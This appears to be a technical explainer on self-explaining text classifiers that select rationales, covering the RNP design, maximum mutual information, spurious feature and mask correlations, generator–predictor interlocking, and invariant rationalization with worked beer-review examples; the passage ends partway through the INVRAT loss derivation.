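# Invariant rationalization and distribution matching as remedies for spurious rationales in text classifiers

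## How does a self-explaining text classifier choose its rationale?

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example by marking a product review "favourable" or "unfavourable". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a reader can't tell from their learned parameters why a text received its label. One way to address this is selective rationalization, in which the classifier first selects a short piece of the text, called the rationale, and then predicts the label from that piece alone. A reader can then see which words the prediction could depend on.

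A self-explaining classifier trained only to predict well can select the wrong words as its rationale, and two methods try to correct this. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that requires the rationale to predict the label equally well in different subsets of the data. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed distribution matching, which makes the classifier treat the rationale much as it treats the full text. Both methods modify an older design from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (RNP; Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016).

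### One review through the pipeline

RNP consists of two neural networks. The generator takes the full text as input and outputs a mask, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word, in which 1 means that the word is selected. The predictor receives only the selected words and outputs the label. (The names vary: other papers call the generator an extractor, explainer or selector.)

Lei and colleagues reproduce a beer review whose writer gave five stars for look and four for smell. The first 20 of its 61 words give a general impression, the next 22 describe colour and carbonation, and the last 19 describe the aroma. Suppose the task is to predict the rating for look.

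The program turns each word into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The generator runs through the review in both directions and computes, for every word in its context, a probability of selection. A draw from these probabilities gives the mask. If all goes well, it has 20 zeros, then six ones for the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", then 35 zeros. The program multiplies each word's vector by its digit, so the six selected words keep their vectors and the other 55 become vectors of zeros. With $X$ for the text, $m$ for the mask and $Z$ for the rationale, this is

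$$Z = m \odot X = (m_1x_1, \dots, m_lx_l).$$

The predictor computes a label from $Z$, and the loss measures how wrong that label is. Lei and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Later work mostly reduces ratings to positive and negative and uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32, and a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.74. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss. The training data contain reviews and ratings but no marked words, so the generator learns which words matter only from the predictor's success or failure.

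### The maximum mutual information criterion

Behind this procedure stands a definition of the best rationale. It needs two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a label $Y$ is the uncertainty about the label before one has read anything:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If half of all reviews are positive, this is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(Y|Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one has read the rationale. If every rationale settles the label with 90% probability, 0.47 bits remain. Mutual information is the difference, here 0.53 bits:

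$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z).$$

The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion picks the rationale that is most informative about the label, within a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted masks:

$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{S}} I(Y;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = m \odot X.$$

Since the selection has no effect on $H(Y)$, maximizing mutual information amounts to minimizing $H(Y|Z)$. Nobody can compute that directly, because the true probability of a label given a piece of text is unknown. The predictor's output $\hat{Y}$ stands in for it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, write out what the substitution does to the average loss:

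$$H_c(Y,\hat{Y}|Z) = H(Y|Z) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y|Z)\,\|\,P(\hat{Y}|Z)\big).$$

The left side is the cross-entropy that training minimizes. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. With a perfect predictor, the training loss therefore equals the quantity that the MMI criterion minimizes.

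An imperfect predictor can reverse the ranking of rationales. Suppose one passage makes a label 90% likely, but the predictor fits such passages badly and outputs 70%. The loss is 0.64 bits. A second passage makes the label only 85% likely, but the predictor has learned that probability exactly, so the loss is 0.61 bits. Training favours the second passage although the first is more informative. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) therefore states that the equivalence requires both networks to be powerful enough and training to reach the global optimum of the loss. Even then, training selects the most informative text, which may still be the wrong text.

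### Keeping the rationale short, and training through a discrete mask

Extra words can never reduce mutual information. Without further restrictions the full review would always be an optimal rationale, and a useless one. RNP therefore adds two penalties to the loss. In the form that Chang and colleagues use, and that later papers have widely copied, they are

$$\Omega(m) = \lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t - \alpha\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}|m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

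The first term, the sparsity penalty, grows as the selected share of the words moves away from a target $\alpha$, such as 10%. The second, the continuity penalty, counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1. Selecting the six-word colour phrase in the beer review requires two switches, one at each end, while selecting six isolated words in the middle of the review would require twelve. The experimenter has to tune the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which set how much each penalty counts relative to prediction loss. Chang and colleagues also describe a stricter alternative in which the generator only chooses where a block of fixed length begins.

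The mask also makes the generator hard to train. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss. A tiny change in a selection probability usually leaves the mask's zeros and ones unchanged, so no gradient reaches the generator. Lei and colleagues got around this by sampling several masks for each review, computing the loss for each, and shifting the generator's probabilities toward the masks with lower loss.

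Most later systems use one or both of two shortcuts. A straight-through estimator keeps the hard zeros and ones when it computes the prediction, but calculates gradients as if the rounding step had not been there. Gumbel-softmax replaces the draw with a smooth formula. It adds random noise $g$ to the generator's scores $a$ for "not selected" (0) and "selected" (1), then divides by a temperature $\tau$:

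$$s_t = \frac{\exp((a_{t,1}+g_{t,1})/\tau)}{\exp((a_{t,0}+g_{t,0})/\tau)+\exp((a_{t,1}+g_{t,1})/\tau)}.$$

At a high temperature, $s_t$ varies smoothly and gives steady gradients; at a temperature near zero, it is close to 0 or 1. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) combines the two shortcuts and lowers the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. Its basic architecture is otherwise the one Lei and colleagues used ten years earlier.

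### What the design guarantees

Unselected words cannot contribute to the predictor's output because they reach it as zeros. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* calls this property "certification of exclusion". Attention weights, which many networks use to emphasize some words over others, lack this property, since a word with a low weight can still have a large effect on the prediction.

The guarantee holds only for a fixed mask. Replacing "delicious" with "disgusting" in the opening sentence of the beer review does not change the predictor's output if the mask stays the same. But the generator takes the whole review as input, so the replacement may change the mask and therefore the prediction. The guarantee also does not ensure that the selected words are the right ones. It would still hold if the generator selected the sentence about aroma for the question about look.

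Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The aroma sentence is an implausible explanation for a rating of look, but it may still be faithful if the predictor relied on it.

Post-hoc methods run the opposite risk. They take a trained classifier and estimate which words mattered to it. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input, while Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's gradients. These methods are convenient because they need no special training. But the classifier had access to the full text, so the words they highlight may look sensible without having driven the prediction.

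Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, hold that excluding the unselected words from the predictor's input secures faithfulness, so researchers can concentrate on plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg are more wary, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their reason, given in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), is that a generator could decide the label itself and encode it in the position of the words it selects, using the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other. The predictor would then read the label from the position and ignore the words.

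To test whether masks carry such information, they trained a separate network to guess a model's decisions from its masks alone, with all words removed. For RNP on film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. This shows that the signal was available to RNP's predictor, but not that the predictor used it. Withholding the unselected words establishes only which words the predictor received, not how it used them or why the generator chose them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

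### The two benchmarks and the F1 score

Plausibility is easier to measure, given texts in which people have marked the relevant words. Two collections of reviews serve as the standard tests.

*Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) introduced BeerAdvocate, a dataset of about 1.5 million beer reviews that average about 145 words. Reviewers give up to five stars each for appearance, aroma (or smell), palate, taste and the beer overall, and researchers rescale these ratings to between 0 and 1. For 994 reviews, annotators recorded which aspect each sentence discusses. Researchers normally use appearance, aroma and palate in experiments, and train a separate model for each.

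The second benchmark, HotelReview, consists of TripAdvisor reviews with ratings for location, service and cleanliness. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had annotators mark the relevant words in 200 reviews per aspect for *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*. They also set the rule usually used to convert ratings into labels. It counts a beer rating of 0.4 or less as negative and one of 0.6 or more as positive, divides hotel reviews at three stars, and excludes reviews in between.

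The versions that Liu, Deng and colleagues used in 2025 give an idea of the proportions:

| Aspect | Training reviews | Reviews with marked words | Share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 33,782 | 936 | 18.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 30,338 | 877 | 15.6% |
| Beer: palate | 27,304 | 805 | 12.4% |
| Hotel: location | 14,472 | 200 | 8.5% |
| Hotel: service | 101,484 | 200 | 11.5% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 150,098 | 200 | 8.9% |

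The training sets hold equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but the marked beer reviews are far from balanced. For appearance, 923 of the 936 are positive.

Three numbers describe the overlap between the words a model selects and the words annotators marked. Precision $P$ is the share of selected words that annotators marked. Recall $R$ is the share of marked words that the model selected. Rationale F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

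Suppose an annotator has marked the whole 22-word sentence on colour and carbonation in the beer review, and a model selects the six-word colour phrase plus two words from the aroma sentence. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, recall is 6/22, or 27%, and F1 is 40%. Without the two stray words, precision would be perfect but F1 would still be only 43%, because the model would have selected only six of the 22 marked words. F1 depends heavily on how much text a model may select, so comparisons are fair only at similar sparsity. There is a separate dispute over whether overlap with human marks is a good measure at all.

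Liu, Deng and colleagues measured an F1 of 66.5 for RNP on beer appearance and 51.2 on palate, with about 15% of the words selected. LIME scored 47.7 and 5.6. On this measure, at least, the self-explaining design did much better than the post-hoc one.

Lei and colleagues reported only precision, counting a selected word as correct if it fell in a sentence about the target aspect. Their best generator scored 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate, compared with 81%, 88% and 65% for a model that selected words by attention weight. They filtered the training data first because ratings of different aspects had an average pairwise correlation of 63.5% in the full collection, which they thought could confuse the model. For each aspect, they selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the other ratings predicted that aspect's rating poorly. They excluded taste because its correlation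 with the overall rating stayed above 50% even after filtering.

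## Why does the generator select text that does not support the label?

A generator can select the wrong text in two ways. It may select a passage that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't the basis for it, such as praise for a beer's taste when the label rates its smell. Or it may select something unrelated to the label, such as a punctuation mark, but only in texts of one class, so that the selection itself reveals the label. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu and colleagues call the first association, which already exists in the dataset, a feature correlation, and the second, which the generator creates, a mask correlation.

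INVRAT, the invariance method of Chang and colleagues, addresses feature correlation, while DMR, the distribution-matching method of Huang and colleagues, mainly guards against mask correlation.

### Three sentences that predict the same score

To illustrate feature correlation, Chang and colleagues use a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, with a positive score for smell. One sentence describes the smell, including grass and lemon peel. The next is about the palate, which the reviewer calls similar to the aroma. The last sums the beer up as funky, crisp and easy to drink. A predictor could guess the smell score from any of these sentences, but only the sentence about smell justifies it.

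They turn the example into a small model in which every variable is either 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable). The smell sentence $X_1$ influences the smell score $Y$. The score influences the overall sentence $X_2$, since a reviewer who liked the smell tends to like the beer. The palate sentence $X_3$ has no direct link to the score but depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$. The probabilities are

$$P(X_1=1)=0.5, \qquad P(Y=X_1)=0.9, \qquad P(X_2=Y)=0.9,$$

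where the two values of 0.9 hold for favourable and unfavourable cases alike. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree, $X_3$ takes the same value. If they disagree, $X_3$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The smell sentence predicts the score with probability 0.9 by assumption. For the overall sentence, the model gives the probability of the sentence given the score, and Bayes' rule turns this around. Half of all scores are positive, so

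$$P(Y=1|X_2=1)=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=0.9.$$

The palate sentence takes one more step. When the score is positive, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each favourable with probability 0.9, independently of each other. Both are favourable with probability 0.81, and then $X_3$ is too. They disagree with probability 0.18, and in half of those cases $X_3$ is favourable. Therefore

$$P(X_3=1|Y=1)=0.81+0.09=0.9.$$

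Bayes' rule again gives $P(Y=1|X_3=1)=0.9$, and the calculation for negative scores is the same.

Each sentence therefore removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the score. The MMI criterion ranks all three sentences equally, so chance determines which one a trained generator selects.

If the overall sentence matched the score 92% of the time instead of 90%, it would provide 0.60 bits, and MMI would rank it above the smell sentence instead of ranking the two equally. Loosening the length limit to allow two sentences wouldn't help, because MMI would select the smell and overall sentences together. The pair leaves only 0.26 bits of uncertainty, while the smell sentence alone leaves 0.47. More data and better networks don't solve this problem, since the criterion itself gives the wrong ranking. Chang and colleagues address it by adding information about which subset of the data each review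 comes from.

The arrows in such a model are assumptions, and Liu and colleagues draw them differently. In their version, comments on smell and taste are correlated because both depend on something unobserved, for instance whether the beer comes from a reputable brand. Brand reputation $U$ is good or bad with equal probability. The smell comment and the taste comment each match it with probability 0.9, and the smell score matches the smell comment with probability 0.9. Given a favourable taste comment, the probability of a favourable smell comment is

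$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=0.82,$$

and the probability of a positive smell score is

$$0.82\times 0.9+0.18\times 0.1=0.756.$$

Here MMI correctly ranks the smell comment above the taste comment, since the smell comment provides 0.53 bits about the score and the taste comment only 0.20. Liu and colleagues worry that training may never find the smell comment, because a predictor that has learned to use taste comments does fairly well and the generator may settle on them. A correlation between features can therefore make the wrong text score best under the criterion, as in Chang and colleagues' model, or it can keep training from finding the best rationale when the criterion is sound.

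### A code in the mask

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a beer review with a negative aroma label. The reviewer complains that the beer smells of stale cereal grains and little else. RNP selected a single dash from this review and correctly predicted "negative". A dash presumably has nothing to do with how a beer smells, but if the generator selects dashes from negative reviews and avoids them in positive ones, the predictor only has to check for a dash.

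Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain both full stops and commas. The presence of a full stop in a review therefore does not help predict its label. But the generator reads the whole review, and suppose it can predict the label correctly 80% of the time. It selects a full stop when it predicts positive and a comma when it predicts negative. Of the 100 full-stop rationales, 80 come from positive reviews. A predictor that answers "positive" to every full stop and "negative" to every comma will be right 80% of the time.

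Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace this to an approximation that earlier work had overlooked. Researchers had treated the pairs of rationale and label that arise in training as samples from $P(Y,Z)$, the joint distribution of labels and pieces of text. In fact a particular generator $g$ selected every one of those pieces, so the pairs come from $P(Y,Z|g)$. A trivial pattern $T$, such as a full stop, can be independent of the label in the dataset and still depend on it once a generator has done the selecting:

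$$Y \perp T \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad Y \perp T \mid g.$$

In the example above, $P(Y=1|T)$ is 0.5 and $P(Y=1|T,g)$ is 0.8. Training can widen the gap because each update to the generator depends on both the pattern it selected and the label.

The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, as usually stated, doesn't rule out codes in which the generator signals the label through its choice of tokens. The mask depends on the text, so a rationale carries information about which words were selected as well as about the words themselves, and mutual information counts both. A code can even score higher than a rationale that supports the label, because a short phrase usually loses some of the information in the full review, while a single punctuation mark can convey the label the generator predicted from the whole review.

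Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had already described the extreme form of this problem in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and named it degeneration. In their example, the generator selects the first word for one class and the last word for the other, which is a one-word version of the positional code that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. Yu and colleagues point out that any design like RNP's can degenerate if its generator is powerful enough to guess the label accurately.

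They could show the effect because their "introspective" generator made it more likely. The generator first predicts the label from the full text, then uses that prediction as an extra input when selecting words. On beer reviews for appearance, with 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from RNP's 82.1% to 87.1%, almost the 87.6% of a classifier that received the full text. However, precision against the human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. With 20% selected, accuracy was 87.5%, but recall was 59.6%, compared with 80.0% for RNP.

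Most of the selected words did concern appearance, since precision was still 68%, compared with 18% for random selection. A second test, on reviews cut down to their sentences about appearance, gives stronger evidence. The introspective model selected about eight words per review and predicted the label with 87.0% accuracy. Yu and colleagues then trained another classifier on the words it had left out, which reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% for the words left after a random selection. The introspective model's rationales thus removed less of the sentiment than random ones did, yet its predictor was far more accurate than one trained on random words, which reached 74.3%. Both results are hard to explain unless the selection itself carried part of the label.

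In their 2022 experiments on predicting the palate rating of beers, Liu and colleagues first taught RNP's generator to signal the label by selecting the first word of a review if the label was positive and leaving it out if the label was negative. Once this signal matched the label at a chosen rate, they trained the generator together with a fresh predictor in the usual way.

| Accuracy of the planted code | Final prediction accuracy | Rationale F1 |
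|---|---|---|
| No code planted | 90.0% | 65.5 |
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 |

Selecting the same number of words at random would give an F1 of about 13, so the rationales in the last two rows were worse than random. Prediction accuracy barely changed, and was slightly higher when F1 was 8.8 than when it was 43.9. Someone who tuned the model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with the worst rationales in the table.

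Degeneration may be rarer when the label is a number. Yu and colleagues argue that predicting a rating on a scale gives the generator finer feedback than predicting one of two classes, which makes a code less likely to arise. When they retrained RNP to predict the original ratings, its precision was 90.1%, compared with 86.1% for two classes. Lei and colleagues used ratings in 2016, which might be one reason their rationales looked so good.

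### How a predictor learns from meaningless selections

Nobody plants a code in an ordinary model, so it has to develop during training. Conditions early in training favour this. A review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ possible masks, about $4\times10^{43}$. An untrained generator selects among them more or less at random, and the predictor must learn from whatever text it receives.

In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues tested what a predictor does with text chosen without regard to the label. They trained a generator only to keep its selections to about 10% of each beer review, so its choices had nothing to do with the label, which was the aroma rating. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts.

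The fragments do not seem to have contained enough comments about aroma to explain this, because the predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. Correlations between aspects are an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the experiment used the version of the beer data that Lei and colleagues had filtered to weaken them.

The 95% figure did not carry over to validation reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A working code between the generator and predictor would carry over, because the generator would apply it to new reviews as well. This generator had no access to the labels, and nothing made its selections track them, so the predictor must have been fitting chance patterns in the training set. The 58% may also be a little low, because the full-text predictor was not trained on fragments. Yu and colleagues trained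 a classifier to predict appearance rather than aroma from a random tenth of each beer review, and it reached 65.7%, still far below 95%.

Overfitting alone can cause the generator to select text that does not support the label, because the generator learns only from the training loss. If the predictor achieves a low loss on meaningless fragments, training does little to push the generator towards better ones. If the generator happens to select dashes slightly more often from negative reviews, the predictor may learn to treat a dash as a negative sign. Selecting dashes from negative reviews then lowers the loss, so the generator does it more often, and the dash becomes a code for the negative label that also works on new reviews.

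### Interlocking

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* gives a general account of this feedback between the two networks. Suppose a review has two sentences, of which $X_1$ is the more informative, but an unlucky start leads the generator to select only $X_2$. The predictor learns to use $X_2$ and gets no practice with $X_1$. If the generator now tries $X_1$, the predictor handles it badly and the loss goes up, so the generator returns to $X_2$. Neither network can improve the result by changing on its own. The paper calls this interlocking and illustrates it with the following losses:

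| | Predictor fitted to $X_1$ | Predictor fitted to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects $X_1$ | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects $X_2$ | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1, in the top left corner. The loss in the bottom right corner is 2, but it rises to 10 if only the generator changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes. The bottom right corner is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing alone.

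A theorem in the same paper locates the cause in the shape of the loss. Let $\pi$ be the generator's policy, that is, the probabilities with which it selects each sentence, and let $L^*(\pi)$ be the loss after the predictor has adapted fully to that policy. For any two policies and any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$L^*\big(\beta\pi^{(1)}+(1-\beta)\pi^{(2)}\big)\;\geq\;\beta L^*(\pi^{(1)})+(1-\beta)L^*(\pi^{(2)}).$$

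When a generator mixes two policies, a single predictor's loss is the weighted average of its losses under each. Giving each policy its own best predictor can only lower that average or leave it unchanged, because each does at least as well on its policy as the shared predictor does. The lowest achievable loss is therefore a concave function of the generator's policy, which means that, plotted between two policies, it never falls below the straight line joining its ends.

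In the example, the loss is 2 if the generator always selects $X_2$ and 1 if it always selects $X_1$. Between these points, the loss curve may bulge upward. If the loss rises as soon as the generator starts selecting $X_1$ some of the time, training will push the generator back to $X_2$, because training follows the slope downhill. A concave curve can rise this way but doesn't have to. If one predictor handled both sentences as well as two predictors each trained on one of them, the loss would fall in a straight line from 2 to 1, and training could move the generator to $X_1$.

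This failure is easy to produce in practice. The experimenters pre-trained RNP's predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually concerns appearance, and then trained both networks to predict aroma or palate. After 10 rounds of pre-training, the aroma model largely recovered, with an F1 of 61.5. After 20 rounds, it selected the first sentence in 80.5% of the test reviews, although that sentence contained the marked words in only 0.5% of them, and F1 fell to 11.0. The palate model selected the first sentence every time after 20 rounds, with an F1 of 0.6. Its accuracy also fell, to 75.6% compared with 83.8% in ordinary training. This kind of failure is easier to notice than one in which the generator encodes the label in the mask.

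A second experiment combined interlocking with a feature correlation. The experimenters added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, and the choice of mark agreed with the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The genuine passages allow better predictions than that, so MMI would still favour them. But at 80% agreement, RNP selected the first sentence in 99.9% of the aroma reviews, and F1 was 3.4. For palate, it selected the first sentence every time with even 75% agreement. A correlate can therefore displace the true rationale despite being less informative, perhaps just because the predictor learns it sooner.

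The relative learning speeds of the generator and predictor seem to matter. Liu and colleagues (2022) varied both speeds in RNP and usually got better rationales when the predictor learned more slowly than the generator. The best result came when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's. A slower predictor has less opportunity to fit early selections before the generator improves them.

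These experiments induced the failure deliberately, and it is milder in ordinary training. On unaltered beer reviews, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* reports that RNP selected the "overall" comments in more than 20% of cases during the first seven rounds of training for aroma or palate. For palate, it also selected comments on aroma in more than 20% of cases during the first six rounds. Training for appearance showed no severe interlocking. The finished models reached F1 scores of 65.9 for aroma and 51.0 for palate, so further training had corrected many of these early choices, though some rationales still consisted of "overall" comments.

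Dai and Goebel (2026) still treat the mutual dependence of the two networks as a "chicken and egg" problem, and argue that it gets much worse when the networks are small. In one of their examples, a small model misclassified a film review because it was misled by the reviewer's complaints about a television adaptation of the film.

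## How does invariance across environments exclude spurious text?

In the gueuze example, the smell, overall and palate sentences all predict the smell score equally well, so the MMI criterion can't distinguish the right one from the others. INVRAT also uses the environment each training review comes from, which is a subset of the data such as the reviews of one brand of beer. It selects text that supports the same prediction in every environment. If a favourable overall comment makes a positive smell score 90% likely for one brand and 93% likely for another, the comment doesn't meet this requirement.

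### Predictors that stay optimal everywhere

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can do well by looking only at the background, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of those from the other. The strength of the link between pasture and cows varies between the countries, which is a sign that it may not hold elsewhere, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Shuffling the two collections together removes the information needed to see this difference.

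They also give a small numerical model. A cause $X_1$ varies around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and a consequence $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one environment $\sigma^2$ is 10 and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictions of $Y$ are then:

| Features used | Environment with $\sigma^2=10$ | Environment with $\sigma^2=20$ |
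|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1.00\,X_1$ | $1.00\,X_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $0.95\,X_2$ | $0.98\,X_2$ |
| Both | $0.09\,X_1+0.91\,X_2$ | $0.05\,X_1+0.95\,X_2$ |

Using both features gives the smallest error in each environment, but only the rule based on $X_1$ alone is the same in both environments. It is also the only rule that still works after a drastic change to $X_2$. If someone fixed $X_2$ at a million, the other rules would predict values near a million whatever the outcome was.

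Arjovsky and colleagues call a predictor invariant if a single classifier, applied to the chosen features, is optimal in every environment. For cross-entropy loss, this means the probability of each label given those features is the same in every environment.

Causes pass this test if the probability of an outcome given its direct causes stays the same in every environment where nothing has interfered with the outcome itself, a condition that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam et al., 2020) describes as modularity. When the number of environments is limited, features that aren't causes can pass too, and so can useless features. In the model above, $Y$ averages zero in both environments, so a rule that ignores all features and always predicts zero is invariant. A method therefore has to look for features that are informative as well as invariant.

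### The two-environment example

INVRAT combines these two requirements by adding a constraint to the MMI criterion:

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{S}} I(Y;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z=m\odot X,\quad Y\perp E\mid Z.$$

Here $E$ is the environment, and the last condition means that once the rationale is known, knowing the environment does not help predict the label. Chang and colleagues assume that the environment can affect what reviewers write but has no direct effect on the score. A brand may have better-smelling beers and therefore receive more favourable smell comments, but a given smell comment must imply the same distribution of scores for every brand.

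Adding a second environment to the gueuze model shows what the constraint does. The first environment, $e_1$, keeps the old probabilities. In the second, $e_2$, the smell sentence is favourable in 60% of reviews instead of 50%. Everything else works as before, including the assumption that the score matches the smell sentence with probability 0.9.

The overall sentence depends on the score, so its predictive value changes with the share of positive scores. In $e_2$ that share is

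$$P(Y=1)=0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=0.58.$$

The overall sentence still matches the score 90% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1|X_2=1)=\frac{0.9\times0.58}{0.9\times0.58+0.1\times0.42}=\frac{0.522}{0.564}\approx0.926,$$

$$P(Y=0|X_2=0)=\frac{0.9\times0.42}{0.9\times0.42+0.1\times0.58}=\frac{0.378}{0.436}\approx0.867.$$

Both values were 0.9 in $e_1$. Positive scores are now more common, so a favourable overall comment is more often right and an unfavourable one is more often wrong.

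For the palate sentence there is a shortcut. It copies the smell and overall sentences when they agree and is random when they disagree, so its chance of being favourable is the average of theirs. In $e_2$ a positive score occurs together with a favourable smell sentence in 54% of reviews and with a favourable overall sentence in 52.2%, so it occurs with a favourable palate sentence in 53.1%. The corresponding figures for negative scores are 6%, 4.2% and 5.1%. Therefore

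$$P(Y=1|X_3=1)=\frac{0.531}{0.531+0.051}\approx0.912,$$

and the same method gives 0.883 for $P(Y=0|X_3=0)$.

| Sentence | $P(Y=1)$ if favourable, $e_1$ | Same, $e_2$ | $P(Y=0)$ if unfavourable, $e_1$ | Same, $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, $X_1$ | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall, $X_2$ | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Palate, $X_3$ | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.883 |

Of the three sentences, only the smell sentence satisfies the constraint on its own. Combinations of sentences are a harder case. A shift in how often beers smell good was enough to rule out the overall comment, without anyone marking such comments as suspect or changing how they relate to scores.

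Environment labels are essential here because pooled data alone cannot reveal which features are invariant, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN*. In their example, a feature $A$ matches the label 75% of the time and a feature $B$ 85% of the time. In one case, $A$ matches at 75% in both of two equally large environments while $B$ matches at 80% in one and 90% in the other, so only $A$ is invariant. In the other case, $B$ matches at 85% in both while $A$ matches at 80% and 70%, so only $B$ is invariant. The pooled data are identical in both cases, including the frequency of every combination of $A$, $B$ and label.

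They then built both cases from images of handwritten digits, with the digit's shape as $A$ and its colour as $B$. In the test images the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training on the pooled images reached 14.5% test accuracy when shape was the stable feature and 80.1% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, given the environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

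### From independence to a gap between two losses

A generator cannot easily learn from a condition like $Y\perp E\mid Z$, which either holds or fails. Chang and colleagues therefore rewrite it in terms of entropy. They compare $H(Y|Z)$ with $H(Y|Z,E)$, the uncertainty that remains if one also knows the environment. The difference between them is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$H(Y|Z)-H(Y|Z,E)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y|Z,E)\,\|\,P(Y|Z)\big)\Big].$$

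The difference is therefore zero exactly when the label has the same probability in every environment, given the rationale:

$$Y\perp E\mid Z\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad H(Y|Z)=H(Y|Z,E).$$

Cross-entropy losses can estimate both entropies. One only has to train a predictor that receives the rationale and another that receives the rationale and the environment, and compare how well they do. If half the reviews come from each environment, two perfect predictors would have these losses in the gueuze example, in bits:

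| Selected sentence | Loss without environment | Loss with environment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.4690 | 0.4690 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.4673 | 0.4656 | 0.0017 |
| Palate | 0.4686 | 0.4682 | 0.0004 |

On the pooled reviews, the MMI criterion would choose the overall sentence, which now has the lowest loss without the environment. The gap correctly identifies the smell sentence, but the differences are tiny. Chang and colleagues trained on batches of 500 reviews, and in a batch of that size chance alone would change the measured gap for the overall sentence by roughly 0.003 bits, more than the gap itself. The environments must differ more than this for the method to be practical. If the overall sentence matched the score 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, with positive and negative scores equally common in both, the gap would be 0.047 bits, nearly 30 times larger.

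### Three networks and their losses

INVRAT keeps RNP's generator $g$ and has two predictors. The environment-agnostic predictor $f_i$ receives only the rationale, like the predictor in RNP. The environment-aware predictor $f_e$ also receives the environment. Training adjusts each of them to reduce its own cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i^*=\min_{f_i}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Y;f_i(Z))\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_e^*=\min_{f_e}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Y;f_e(Z,E))\big].$$

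If both networks are flexible enough, these minimum losses equal $H(Y|Z)$ and $H(Y|Z,E)$. The generator's loss is the environment-agnostic loss plus a penalty on the gap:

$$\min_g\;\mathcal{L}_i^*+\lambda\,h(\mathcal{L}_i^*-\mathcal{L}_e^*).$$

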